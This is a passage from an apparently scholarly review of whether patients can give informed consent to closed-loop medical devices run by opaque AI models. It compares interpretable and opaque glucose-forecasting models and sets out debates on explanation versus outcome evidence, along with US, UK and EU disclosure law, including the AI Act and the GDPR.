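Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful inputs such as age or number of past offences. In her work on New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, calling it unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need an opaque model.

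Rudin also suggests why a simple model might be nearly as accurate as a complex one. A limited dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and she calls these models a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She presents this as a theory, and it doesn't guarantee that an accurate simple model exists for any particular dataset. Her examples come from tables of facts about people or equipment, whereas a closed-loop device reads a continuous signal.

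Della Cioppa and colleagues tested their formulas on physiological data, comparing them with published results for other models on the same six people with type 1 diabetes. The typical error below is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. The last column gives the share of forecasts during low glucose that were wrong enough, in level or rate of change, to be clinically dangerous. An LSTM is a neural network designed for sequences.

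| Model | Training goal | Typical error (mg/dL) | Dangerous errors when glucose was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Small errors | 20.5 | 57.7% |
| Autoregressive formula (weighted past readings) | Small errors | 20.7 | 56.6% |
| Evolved formula | Small errors | 21.3 | 36.3% |
| LSTM | Small errors and clinical safety | 23.5 | 35.8% |
| Evolved formula | Small errors and clinical safety | 23.5 | 7.8% |
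| LSTM | Clinical safety | 47.7 | 7.6% |
| Evolved formula | Clinical safety | 39.9 | 2.6% |

When trained for the same goal, the evolved formulas either did better than the network or were less than 1 mg/dL worse. Even the plain autoregressive formula almost matched the LSTM. This supports Rudin, but the results come from only six people, whose rates of dangerous error varied widely. The standard deviation was 31 percentage points for the evolved formula trained to keep errors small.

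The formula with the fewest dangerous errors is worth reading closely. For the same patient as before, its insulin term is

$$\Theta(I) = 53.29 \times \frac{61.36}{\sqrt{1 + \left[18.80\,(78.77 + \sin I)\right]^2}}$$

A sine only varies between −1 and 1, so adding it to 78.77 hardly changes the total. The term is therefore about 2.2 mmol/L (40 mg/dL) whatever the insulin level. The formula misses few lows in this patient because its forecasts are nearly always much too low. Della Cioppa and colleagues noticed this downward shift and prefer the formulas trained for both goals. Anyone with a calculator can find the cause of the shift in the formula, which is an advantage over a network with the same fault. But because the "insulin term" is nearly constant, subtracting it did not make the forecast depend on insulin in any useful way.

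The evidence on brain signals is more limited. The decoders that predicted slowed movement better than beta power alone also used signals from several brain sites, so the comparison doesn't show how well a readable formula would have done with the same signals.

### Models that select their own evidence

Some developers try to make large networks explainable without adding an explanation afterwards. Rudin describes image-classifying networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular bird, and classify the picture by adding up the similarities. The networks actually use these comparisons to compute their answers, and they were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were built from.

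Yang, Schmatz and colleagues (2026), in *SMILE*, extend the idea of a self-explaining model to diagnosis from several modalities. For each modality, a selection network scores every input and keeps only the *k* highest, for example 20 of 81 clinical measurements. Other networks encode the selected inputs, and a classifier combines them. Training minimises

$$-I(Y;\bar{Z}) + \beta \sum_m I(\tilde{Z}^m; Z^m)$$

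*I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards a combined encoding *Z̄* that is informative about the diagnosis *Y*. The second penalises keeping more of each modality *m*'s original information than necessary, and *β* sets the balance between the two terms.

SMILE had the best result on the main measure in all five datasets. It predicted the severity of COVID-19 with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for the best earlier model. It ranked patients by risk less well in two datasets, on Alzheimer's disease and depression. Its competitors were mostly other complex models, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate a short formula would be.

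Yang and colleagues tested faithfulness only on images, in two of the five datasets. They kept the regions that the explanation marked as important, removed the rest, and measured how far the model's confidence fell. On chest scans it fell by 30.2% for SMILE, 36.4% for LIME and 48.1% for SHAP. On eye images it fell by 9.2%, 12.0% and 15.1%. But SMILE had an advantage because it was trained to classify images with most regions missing, whereas they applied LIME and SHAP to a different model with no built-in selection. It is also odd that SMILE's confidence fell at all, since its classifier is supposed to use only the selected regions, and Yang and colleagues do not explain why it did.

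For genes, they mainly looked for published links between the selected genes and the disease, which tests plausibility. They also replaced the selected inputs with random ones, and accuracy on breast cancer types fell from 87.3% to 70.7%. This shows that the selected inputs carry useful information, but not how the classifier uses it. In the depression data, the brain regions and connections selected for patients and healthy people overlapped substantially. Rudin makes the same complaint about saliency maps, giving an example in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

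SMILE is less opaque than an ordinary network, but it doesn't give a patient a rule to agree to. The selection changes from case to case, and neural networks perform both the selection and the classification. If a pump worked this way, its owner could learn after a dose which readings had contributed to it, but couldn't learn beforehand how the pump would use them.

### Limits of a readable rule

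A readable rule explains little if its inputs mean nothing to the patient. In the trial by Louie and colleagues, the stimulator follows a narrow frequency band selected by a search. A patient can memorize that rule without connecting it to anything they feel, although they can know the limits of the current.

The biology behind a clear rule may also be poorly understood. *Gamma entrainment induced by deep brain stimulation as a biomarker* notes that beta power changes with movement, medication and the stimulation itself, so the device partly responds to its own effects. Stimulation can also produce a gamma rhythm at half the stimulation frequency. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* considers this rhythm a promising additional control signal, but its function is largely unexplored. *Long-term consistency of aperiodic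 and periodic physiomarkers in subthalamic local field potentials* found it in only half of the brain nuclei studied. Clinicians choose even the beta threshold partly by subjective judgement. A patient could therefore know the whole rule without knowing whether it follows their symptoms. Opaque models would have the same problem with the same signals, so this is not an argument for them.

Some device functions may have no simple model that performs as well as an opaque one. Devices that turn brain activity into words for people who cannot speak use neural networks to identify speech sounds and language models to assemble likely sentences. Nobody has shown that a threshold or a short formula can do this. Rudin says she has not yet met a high-stakes problem that needs an opaque model, but she allows that one could exist. The ban she proposes would apply only where an interpretable model performs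 equally well. It would be hard to argue that a paralysed person cannot validly consent to a speech device because its model is opaque. But an insulin pump's user cannot take back a dose the way a speech device's user can see and reject a wrong word.

Fixed limits on a device that acts on the body can give patients some of the assurance that an interpretable model would. Suppose an opaque model sets the insulin dose, but a separate rule caps each dose and stops delivery when measured glucose is below 70 mg/dL. The patient can rely on both limits whatever the model computes. Tighter limits mean the patient has to trust the model less, but they also leave it less room to improve treatment.

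Rudin also makes a weaker proposal, that anyone selling an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A patient choosing an insulin pump could then learn whether the opaque model prevents many more episodes of low blood sugar than an interpretable one.

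## The view that consent needs evidence of outcomes, not explanations

Some philosophers, legal scholars and clinicians consider evidence of outcomes a sound basis for consent, even without an explanation of how a device works. A patient who knew how many episodes of low blood sugar each of two insulin pumps prevented might not mind how either one computed its doses. People already accept many treatments on the same terms. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they still can't say exactly why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder.

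The philosopher Alex John London made this argument in 2019. Theunissen and Browning quote his claim that the opacity of powerful models is "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making". Because doctors' knowledge of causes is so patchy, London thinks that carefully testing whether an intervention works matters most, and that putting explanations ahead of testing harms patients.

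Doctors have also been confident in explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and the chest muscle beneath it, because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. They could have explained this clearly to any patient, but trials later showed that women who had less drastic surgery lived just as long.

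*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable. Opponents of the requirement argue that consent has never required a patient to understand how a treatment works. A drug's leaflet lists its side effects, but for many common drugs nobody fully understands the mechanism. By that standard, a pump user needs to know how often people on the pump have dangerously low blood sugar, and how that compares with her present treatment. The editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* summarises a similar view from Pierce and colleagues, who think that accuracy is enough to justify using a model on today's patient, and that the best reason to want an explanation is that it might improve care for future patients.

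*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a commercial product, the Hypotension Prediction Index, which forecasts low blood pressure during surgery from the shape of the arterial pressure wave. Its developers selected its inputs from millions of measurements and combinations of them, and its output has no simple physiological explanation. An anaesthetist can still use it to prevent low pressure. But the anaesthetist decides how to respond to each warning, whereas a pump acts on its own forecasts.

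### False reassurance about single cases

If London is right, explanations are unnecessary. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, add that explanations can also do harm. Readers of an unfaithful explanation can believe they understand the model better when they don't, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". People also tend to work isolated facts into a story. A pump user who sees "exercise" near the top of a list of scores may build a story around last night's run and trust the pump more as a result.

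Babic and colleagues also point out that a tiny change in the input, such as a few pixels in an image, can produce a very different explanation. A pump might give the same dose on two almost identical nights while its app shows a different reason each time, and the user would have no way to choose between the two reasons.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a related argument in 2021. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), the three accept that explanations can help people study a model's behaviour in general, but deny that they help people judge a single output. Users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for the case in front of them, so they fall back on intuition. Researchers say much the same about saliency maps in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

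Cinà and colleagues reply that this is mainly a problem with images, because a pixel means nothing by itself. Health records contain measurements such as body mass index and glucose, and a clinician who sees which of them drove an output can consider whether that makes sense. The reply is partly convincing for pumps, because their inputs also have clear meanings. If the app attributes a large dose to a 60-gram snack that the user never ate, she can tell that an entry is wrong, but a plain log of her entries would also have shown her this.

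Explanations are more useful to engineers, who can use them to find faults in a model. Abgrall and colleagues mention a model of deaths in intensive care that treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. An engineer who learns this from an explanation can correct the model before any hospital uses it. *From explainability to clinical actionability*, a review of AI for hormone disorders, argues that feature attribution can reveal implausible behaviour but can't establish that a model reduces harm.

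Babic and colleagues want regulators to put less weight on explanations and more on clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices. When they wrote, most AI-based devices in the United States had reached the market by being shown to be substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see what the model does. A pump's owner could use a simulator to see what would happen if she went to bed with her glucose at 140 mg/dL and rising, which would show her how the pump behaves but not why.

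They make an exception for rationing. If a hospital uses a model to decide who gets one of a few dialysis machines, fairness requires reasons that everyone can inspect beforehand, so they would give up some accuracy for an interpretable model. This fairness argument doesn't apply to an insulin pump, which treats only one patient.

### Who tested the device and who answers for it

Theunissen and Browning agree that post-hoc explanations often fail to justify trust, but they don't think accuracy scores justify it either. They describe a Google system that detected diabetic eye disease with about 90% accuracy in well-lit, centred photographs. Photographs taken in clinics were darker and blurrier. The system could not read many of them, and it became a burden to the nurses who had to use it.

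A model can also accurately predict something other than what its users think it predicts. One neural network predicted that people with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. This was true, because hospitals treat them sooner and more intensively. A doctor who concluded that they were safe to send home would have put them in danger. A feature attribution would not have helped, since it would have correctly shown asthma as the main reason for the low predicted risk. Theunissen and Browning think the doctors needed someone to tell them that the predictions applied only to patients who got the usual care.

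Information like this belongs to what they call an institutional explanation. Clinicians learn from it what the designers wanted the system to do, how doctors contributed to the design, how the designers tested it, where its results are uncertain, and when someone will next audit it. The idea draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's point that patients accept a surgeon's consent form because they already trust the training, certification and peer oversight behind the surgeon. Their trust doesn't come from the information in the form.

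Theunissen and Browning also tell an anecdote about a friend whose cancer had disappeared after gruelling chemotherapy. A model predicted that another round would make a recurrence much less likely, and the staff pressed her to have it. They couldn't tell her how the developers had trained the model, which cancers it was most reliable for, what factors it used, or when anyone had last evaluated it. A feature attribution would have supplied only the factors, since the other items concerned the model's history and testing. She was also weighing how miserable the treatment had been, and no information about the model could settle how much that should count.

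The value of an institutional explanation depends on how trustworthy the institution is. A manufacturer that audits its own pump has a commercial interest in the result, and a patient can't repeat the audit. So she would also need to know whether anyone independent checks the results, and who has to investigate and remedy the harm if the software injures her.

### Illnesses of unknown cause

Doctors often treat conditions whose cause they can't find, and they reach some diagnoses only by ruling out everything else. Blackman and Veerapen cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. They found nothing in the literature on whether such patients can give informed consent to treatment, and they suspect a double standard when ethicists question whether patients can consent to the use of opaque models.

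They also present a dilemma about models that recommend treatment. If the clinician has other grounds for the treatment, she can explain those to the patient. If she has none, she cannot assess the model's explanation and has to rely on evidence that the model works. The claim that she cannot assess the explanation is too strong, because a clinician who doesn't know which treatment is best could still recognise that a priest's visit is a bad reason for choosing one.

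A bigger problem for closed-loop devices is that Blackman and Veerapen defend opaque models only when a person makes the final decision. They find the case against autonomous models compelling on grounds of procedural fairness and fundamental rights, which seem to fit a system that allocates hospital beds better than a pump its owner can switch off. Still, their comparison is much less reassuring without a clinician, because a doctor who treats a rash of unknown cause can see how it responds and change the cream, while in a closed loop the model adjusts the treatment.

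### How far a closed-loop device resembles a drug

The comparison with drugs has a similar weakness. A prescriber fixes the dose of a tablet, and next year's tablets will contain the same molecule that researchers tested. An automated insulin system sets a new dose every five minutes from a sensor that may be wrong, and the manufacturer may update the software while the patient is using it. Doctors have a century of experience with insulin, but that doesn't show whether a particular dosing rule is safe.

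Cinà and colleagues call the comparison misguided for a different reason. Medicine already requires more understanding of some tools than of others. Only specialists operate X-ray machines, for example, because the machines can fail in ways that someone has to control. A pump user is more like that operator than like someone taking a tablet, since she has to notice a failing sensor or a blocked tube and take over. This is a good reason to train her to recognise failures, but a weaker reason to explain each dose to her, because radiographers don't get an explanation of each exposure.

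Babic and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion from the comparison. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, and trust that the regulator and other experts have examined the trials. Patients and doctors could rely on a closed-loop device in the same way if someone had examined equally good evidence about it.

### Evidence that would restore the comparison

That evidence would have to come from trials of the whole control policy, including the sensor and the safety limits, in people living ordinary lives. Figures for how well the model forecasts glucose would not be enough. ADAPT-PD, which compared adaptive with continuous stimulation, shows that researchers can run trials of a policy, but rare harms require large ones. Suppose each participant independently has a probability *p* of some serious harm during the trial. The chance that none of *n* participants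 comes to harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest risk that a trial with no such harm leaves open, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{for large } n$$

The limit is 39% for six participants, the number in the week-long test of the 11-kilobyte network, and 1% for 300. A pump that computes 288 doses a day would compute about 12,000 for six people in a week. Those would be weaker evidence than 12,000 independent doses, because they would all come from the same six people in the same week, and perhaps none of the six would have a fever.

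Patients also need results for people like themselves. Theunissen and Browning give the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. Researchers had tested the technology mostly on white people, and a 2020 study found that it often overestimated oxygen in people with darker skin, an error that can hide serious illness. But subgroups are small, which makes their results less certain. If 30 of the 300 people in a pump trial were over 75 and none of them came to harm, the upper limit on the risk of harm for that age group would still be about 10%.

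Even good evidence goes out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted a model from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible while doctors knew so little about the disease. They think hospitals should no longer have relied on the unchanged model without testing it eight months later, when the virus and the people catching it had changed. With a pump, the software may change as well as the patients, so someone has to collect results for each version after its release and tell users if the results get worse.

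A large trial for every update would be impractical. Cinà and colleagues point out that trials are slow and expensive, and often enrol unrepresentative patients. If a new network copies an existing controller, the manufacturer can run both on the same readings and compare the doses. If the doses agreed closely, the old evidence could count for the new version. A network trained on the results of dosing has no existing controller to be compared with, so it would need a new trial, or safety limits that keep its doses within the range earlier trials covered.

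### Averages and the individual patient

A patient could have all this evidence and still not know whether the device would suit her. In ADAPT-PD, more participants gained good hours in the dual-threshold mode than lost them, so someone considering that mode learns that the odds are somewhat in her favour, but not whether she would gain or lose. The woman with breast cancer in Gerdes's example raises the same problem about a system that is usually right.

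Those who favour outcome evidence can reply that an explanation of the device would not tell her either. Anyone can read the stimulator's rule, but it doesn't predict who will do well. She would learn more from results for people with similar symptoms, and most of all from her own. The same implant can run both modes, so she could spend a few weeks on each, ideally without knowing which was on, and keep a diary. A pump user could compare glucose readings from the month before the change with those from the month after.

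Trying a device first works for common effects, if the patient can stop using it. A month's trial would almost certainly miss a seizure that happens once in five years, and a patient cannot try a mastectomy before deciding. For those decisions she has to rely on evidence from other people, and an explanation that accurately identified the facts behind the recommendation made to her would be useful.

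### The questions in dispute

Blackman and Veerapen found no consensus in the publications they reviewed, and no trend towards one. Where closed-loop devices are concerned, the three views part on four questions:

1. What does consent demand? Hatherley and colleagues value some understanding of how a model behaves, Rudin's argument points towards a rule that people can read, and London's towards tested benefits and risks. The answer depends partly on ethics and partly on what the law requires a clinician to disclose.
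2. Are post-hoc explanations faithful? Their defenders can tolerate approximation but not a false account of what the device responds to. Rudin expects such errors. For London's side, the answer matters mainly because a false explanation would be worse than none.
3. Do explanations help people? They might improve a clinician's judgement or a patient's understanding, or they might only increase confidence. Experiments can distinguish between these, provided that they include cases in which the model is wrong.
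4. Do explanations fit a device that acts before anyone can read them?

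## What ethics and law require a patient to be told

Courts in the United States and Britain decide what a doctor must disclose by asking which facts are material to the patient's decision. European Union laws on AI and personal data also give some people a right to an explanation, but they do less for the wearer of a pump or implant than some accounts suggest.

### Material facts

The American test comes from *Canterbury v. Spence*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1972. Jerry Canterbury became paralysed from the waist down after back surgery and a fall from his hospital bed the next day. His surgeon had not told him that the operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it when deciding on the treatment, and it refused to let doctors'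 customs determine what patients are told. About half the American states now use some version of this test, and most of the others use a standard based on what a reasonable doctor would disclose.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* in 2015. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which tends to make babies large. Her obstetrician knew of a 9–10% chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth, but didn't mention it because she thought most women would then ask for a caesarean. The baby was born with cerebral palsy. The court held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it, and that doctors must discuss reasonable alternatives. It warned against reducing materiality to percentages and bombarding patients with technical information they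 can't be expected to grasp.

Courts enforce less disclosure than ethics requires. Under *Canterbury*, a patient can win damages only if the undisclosed risk causes harm and a reasonable person who knew of it would have refused the treatment. Ethically, a doctor wrongs a patient by letting her accept a pump without knowing that it sets its own doses, even if the pump works perfectly.

### Four facts about a closed-loop device

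Four facts might be material to someone considering a closed-loop device: that a model sets the dose, how often the model errs, that the manufacturer may update it, and why it set a particular dose.

Legal scholars have mostly considered software that advises a doctor. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), I. Glenn Cohen concluded that American doctors are generally not liable for not telling patients that a model helped them reach a recommendation. Doctors also draw on textbooks, colleagues and half-remembered cases without listing them for the patient. Cohen thought the case for liability was stronger if the patient asks, if the model is particularly opaque, if it plays an unusually large role in the decision, or if the hospital uses it to cut costs rather than to improve care.

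A closed-loop device is designed to play an outsized role in a patient's care, so she needs to know that it will change her treatment without anyone's approval. It is less clear that she needs to know whether a trained network or an engineer's equations compute the dose. If the network copies an existing controller very closely, its doses carry nearly the same risks, and a reasonable patient would probably make the same decision. If developers instead trained it on the results of dosing, she has reason to hesitate, because nobody has much experience of how it behaves.

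Later writers disagree about disclosure in general. Joshua Hatherley, who defends post-hoc explanations, argues that clinicians have no general obligation to disclose their use of machine learning, and that requiring disclosure could help those responsible for harm avoid blame. Mello, Char and Xu proposed in 2025 that the obligation depend on how much harm a tool could do and whether the patient can act on the information. Their standard strongly supports disclosing a dosing model, because a wrong dose can be dangerous and the patient can choose another pump.

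The clearest example of a material fact is how often the device's errors harm patients, measured for example in severe lows per hundred users a year, rather than how often its forecasts are wrong. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a patient to argue that her surgeon should have told her how much his relative inexperience increased the risk of the operation. A patient offered a new device could make the same argument, and if the trials were too small to give a reliable rate, that uncertainty is also material. Under *Montgomery*, a doctor who knows that a patient drives a lorry for a living should realise that even a small risk of a severe low would matter to her.

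Nobody can describe an update that doesn't exist yet. But before accepting the device, a patient can learn whether the manufacturer can change the dosing rule remotely, who checks the changes, and whether she can refuse them. If she chose the pump because of its trial results, she would probably attach significance to the fact that those results might stop applying. (Whether an update calls for fresh consent is a separate question.)

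Disclosure law gives the least support to explaining why a device acted at a given moment, because the duty to disclose applies before treatment, when the device has not yet acted. A doctor can tell the patient about patterns in advance, for example that an insulin pump tends to cut insulin after exercise, and these may well be material. After a serious incident, a separate duty of candour requires English healthcare providers to tell the patient what they know about it and to apologise. A log of readings and doses might provide enough information for this. An explanation of the model's output becomes material if it helps the patient judge whether the same thing will happen again.

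Materiality therefore mostly supports London's emphasis on tested benefits and risks, but functional understanding can also be material when the device's behaviour would affect a patient's choice.

### The right to explanation in the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its strictest requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) writes that the Act requires organisations using these systems to give affected people clear and meaningful explanations. Ankolekar concludes that patients have a legal basis for seeking explanations of medical recommendations made with AI, but this misreads the Act for most medical devices.

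The right is in Article 86, which AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces as it stood on 27 July 2026. A person has it only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system is on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, leaving aside critical infrastructure.
- A "deployer" took a decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects, which the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.
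- No other EU law already provides the right.

Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Its health entries cover eligibility for public healthcare, the pricing of health insurance, and the triage of emergency patients, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act. Medical devices normally become high-risk through Annex I, which lists the EU's product safety laws, including the Medical Devices Regulation. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs approval from an outside body. Closed-loop systems always need that approval because the Medical Devices Regulation puts them in its highest risk class.

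If a public health service used an AI system to assess eligibility for insulin pumps and refused a woman a pump because of the system's output, she could ask for an explanation under Article 86. If she got the pump, the article would not entitle her to an explanation of any dose the pump gave her.

A second obstacle is that a deployer must make the decision. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. According to MDCG (2025), guidance from a group of national device regulators, the term cannot be equated with "user" in device law, which includes lay people. A woman wearing her own insulin pump is therefore a user but not a deployer, and when the pump delivers insulin on its own, no deployer has made a decision. Adding insulin pumps to Annex III would not solve this. The Service Desk's non-binding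 summary obscures the problem by referring to decisions "made by" high-risk systems.

Even where Article 86 applies, it entitles people only to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The health service could perhaps provide that without feature attribution. The Act also requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is being used for decisions about them, but again only for systems in Annex III.

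### Information for clinics

Article 13, unlike Article 86, covers high-risk medical devices. It requires manufacturers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions. Those instructions bear on all four facts:

| Fact | What the instructions must include |
|---|---|
| A model sets the dose | Intended purpose and arrangements for human oversight |
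| How often it errs | Expected accuracy, circumstances that may affect it, known risks and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups |
| It may be updated | Changes planned at the time of the first assessment, and maintenance, including software updates |
| Why it acted | Where applicable, any capacity to provide information relevant to explaining an output, and how to interpret the logs |

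The words "where applicable" weaken the last item. A manufacturer whose pump offers no explanations could argue that it has nothing to describe.

Article 13 also doesn't require the clinic to pass the information on. Consent law determines whether it must, although the two could reinforce each other. A doctor whose clinic holds results showing more severe lows in people over 75 would find it hard to convince a court that she could not have known of a material risk.

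*Aligning XAI with EU Regulations for Smart Biomedical Devices* (Sovrano, Lognoul and Vilone, 2024) notes that the EU Medical Devices Regulation requires understandable instructions covering matters such as remaining risks, side effects and performance, and that lay users need simpler language than professionals. The regulation also requires manufacturers of implants and of devices in the highest risk class to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, but neither the instructions nor the summary explains individual outputs.

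The high-risk duties have not started yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national systems of assessment. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, including medical devices, as Osborne Clarke's version shows. Systems sold before then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, which could exempt an implant for as long as the patient has it. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use it yet.

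Device makers had wanted to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, reports in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI applications won an exemption but medical devices did not. Under the Omnibus, AI used only to optimise performance or for convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health, as a dosing model's failure plainly would.

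The EU could still narrow Article 13 before it applies to any pump. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that some of the Act's duties, including those in Article 13, can be limited. A separate proposal would go further by moving medical devices to a part of Annex I where the high-risk requirements don't apply unless the Commission specifically adds them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report by the Council of the EU.

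### Whether an insulin dose is a decision

With some exceptions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15, a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR does not limit these rights to a list of high-risk uses.

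The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled in case C-203/22 on what a person must be told about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation responsible for the data must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how. Sending him the algorithm is not enough, but it could be appropriate to tell him how much a change in his data would have changed the result. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that the explanation must let the person check whether the data were accurate.

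If this applied to medical devices, it would count against several kinds of explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would fail because it does not describe what the organisation actually applied. A Shapley value would not show how different data would have changed the result. Giving a patient one of the evolved glucose formulas would be no better than giving her the algorithm. A clinician's plain description of a stimulator's threshold rule comes closer to what the Court asked for, especially if the patient can also see that day's readings.

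It is uncertain whether an insulin dose counts as a decision under Article 22, but the Court has read the word broadly. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen (CJEU)*, known as *SCHUFA*, a German agency calculated credit scores but did not grant or refuse credit. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports that the score was still an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A pump's output leads to a dose more directly, with no one in between, and the dose affects the patient's health. Ankolekar points out that when a clinician formally makes the final decision, as with most clinical AI, the patient may lose any claim under Article 22. A closed loop avoids this problem because no clinician reviews the dose.

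But the cases so far concern organisations that assess people to decide how to deal with them, which is quite different from a pump regulating its owner's glucose. A single dose is also often too small to have a significant effect, so a court might have to treat a whole night of dosing, or the rule that sets the doses, as the decision.

It may also be hard to find anyone who has to answer the request. If the pump computes doses itself and sends no data elsewhere, the manufacturer may not be responsible for that processing. The owner is using the pump privately, and the GDPR exempts purely personal activities. The clinic chose the glucose target but did not compute the dose. Sending the data to the manufacturer's servers changes the position, but the manufacturer might still be responsible only for storing and analysing them.

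Applying Article 22 would also be awkward. Because the pump uses health data, an automated decision would need the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. She would usually also have the right to human intervention and to contest the decision, but insulin can't be removed from her body once delivered, so a clinician could at most review the settings afterwards. For these reasons a court may well be reluctant to call a dose a decision, though the wording of Article 22 doesn't rule that out.

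### Matching explanation methods to legal duties

Sovrano and colleagues assume that a closed-loop implant can fall under the GDPR, and ask which explanation methods would help its manufacturer comply. A legal expert extracted 11 goals from the GDPR, the AI Act and the Medical Devices Regulation, such as understanding the system's risks or why it made a specific decision. Two AI experts listed the questions that different explanation methods can answer, and the team matched these questions to the goals. They reasoned about the methods but did not run them on a device's data or show explanations to patients.

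One of their cases is a brain implant for epilepsy that records electrical activity inside the skull and stimulates the brain when it detects abnormal patterns. They recommend either a simplified model that imitates the opaque one, or a combination of counterfactuals, rules and a ranking of inputs by overall importance. They found no method that explains a decision's consequences, and they think accuracy should normally be tested rather than explained. Both are close to what consent law considers most material.

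A simple example can test the match between counterfactuals and the goal of knowing how to change a future decision. Suppose a pump gives an extra dose whenever it forecasts glucose above 180 mg/dL in half an hour, and calculates the forecast by adding six times the latest five-minute rise to the present reading. With a reading of 150 and a rise of 6, the forecast is 186 and the pump gives the dose. If the reading had been 143 with the same rise, the forecast would have been 179 and the pump would not have given the dose.

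This counterfactual is true of the pump, but the user can't directly set her glucose level to 143. Eating less would have changed the reading, the rise and the pump's earlier doses together. A counterfactual that changes only one of these describes a combination her body might never produce. In the epilepsy case, the patient has no obvious way to alter the recorded brain signal. So the match fails for the wearer, although it may work for a loan applicant who can pay off a debt.

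Counterfactuals are more useful for contesting a decision, another goal the team matched them to. If a finger-prick test shows that the user's glucose was actually 140, she can tell that the pump would not have given the dose if the sensor had read 140 and shown the same rise. This lets her check the data, as the Court of Justice intended for the phone customer, and she may then replace the sensor.

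Sovrano and colleagues caution that using a recommended method doesn't guarantee compliance, and that SHAP assumes independent inputs. Glucose readings taken five minutes apart are far from independent. Their table of matches is a reasonable first shortlist for an engineer, but a regulator would still need tests on the particular device.

### American rules

American law gives patients no general right to an explanation of a device's output. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and their labelling, including instructions and warnings. Courts generally let a manufacturer meet its duty to warn by informing the prescribing doctor, so information tends to reach patients through clinicians, much as it would under Article 13.

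The FDA has also issued non-binding recommendations. In 2024, the FDA and the British and Canadian regulators published principles for devices that use machine learning, asking manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends labelling that discloses the use of AI and describes the model's inputs, outputs, performance and limitations.

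American law is more specific about updates. Since 2022, a manufacturer has been able to submit a plan for future changes to a device and, once the FDA approves it, make those changes without a new application. The FDA can require the plan to include labelling needed to use the device safely as it changes, and notice if the device doesn't work as intended after a change.

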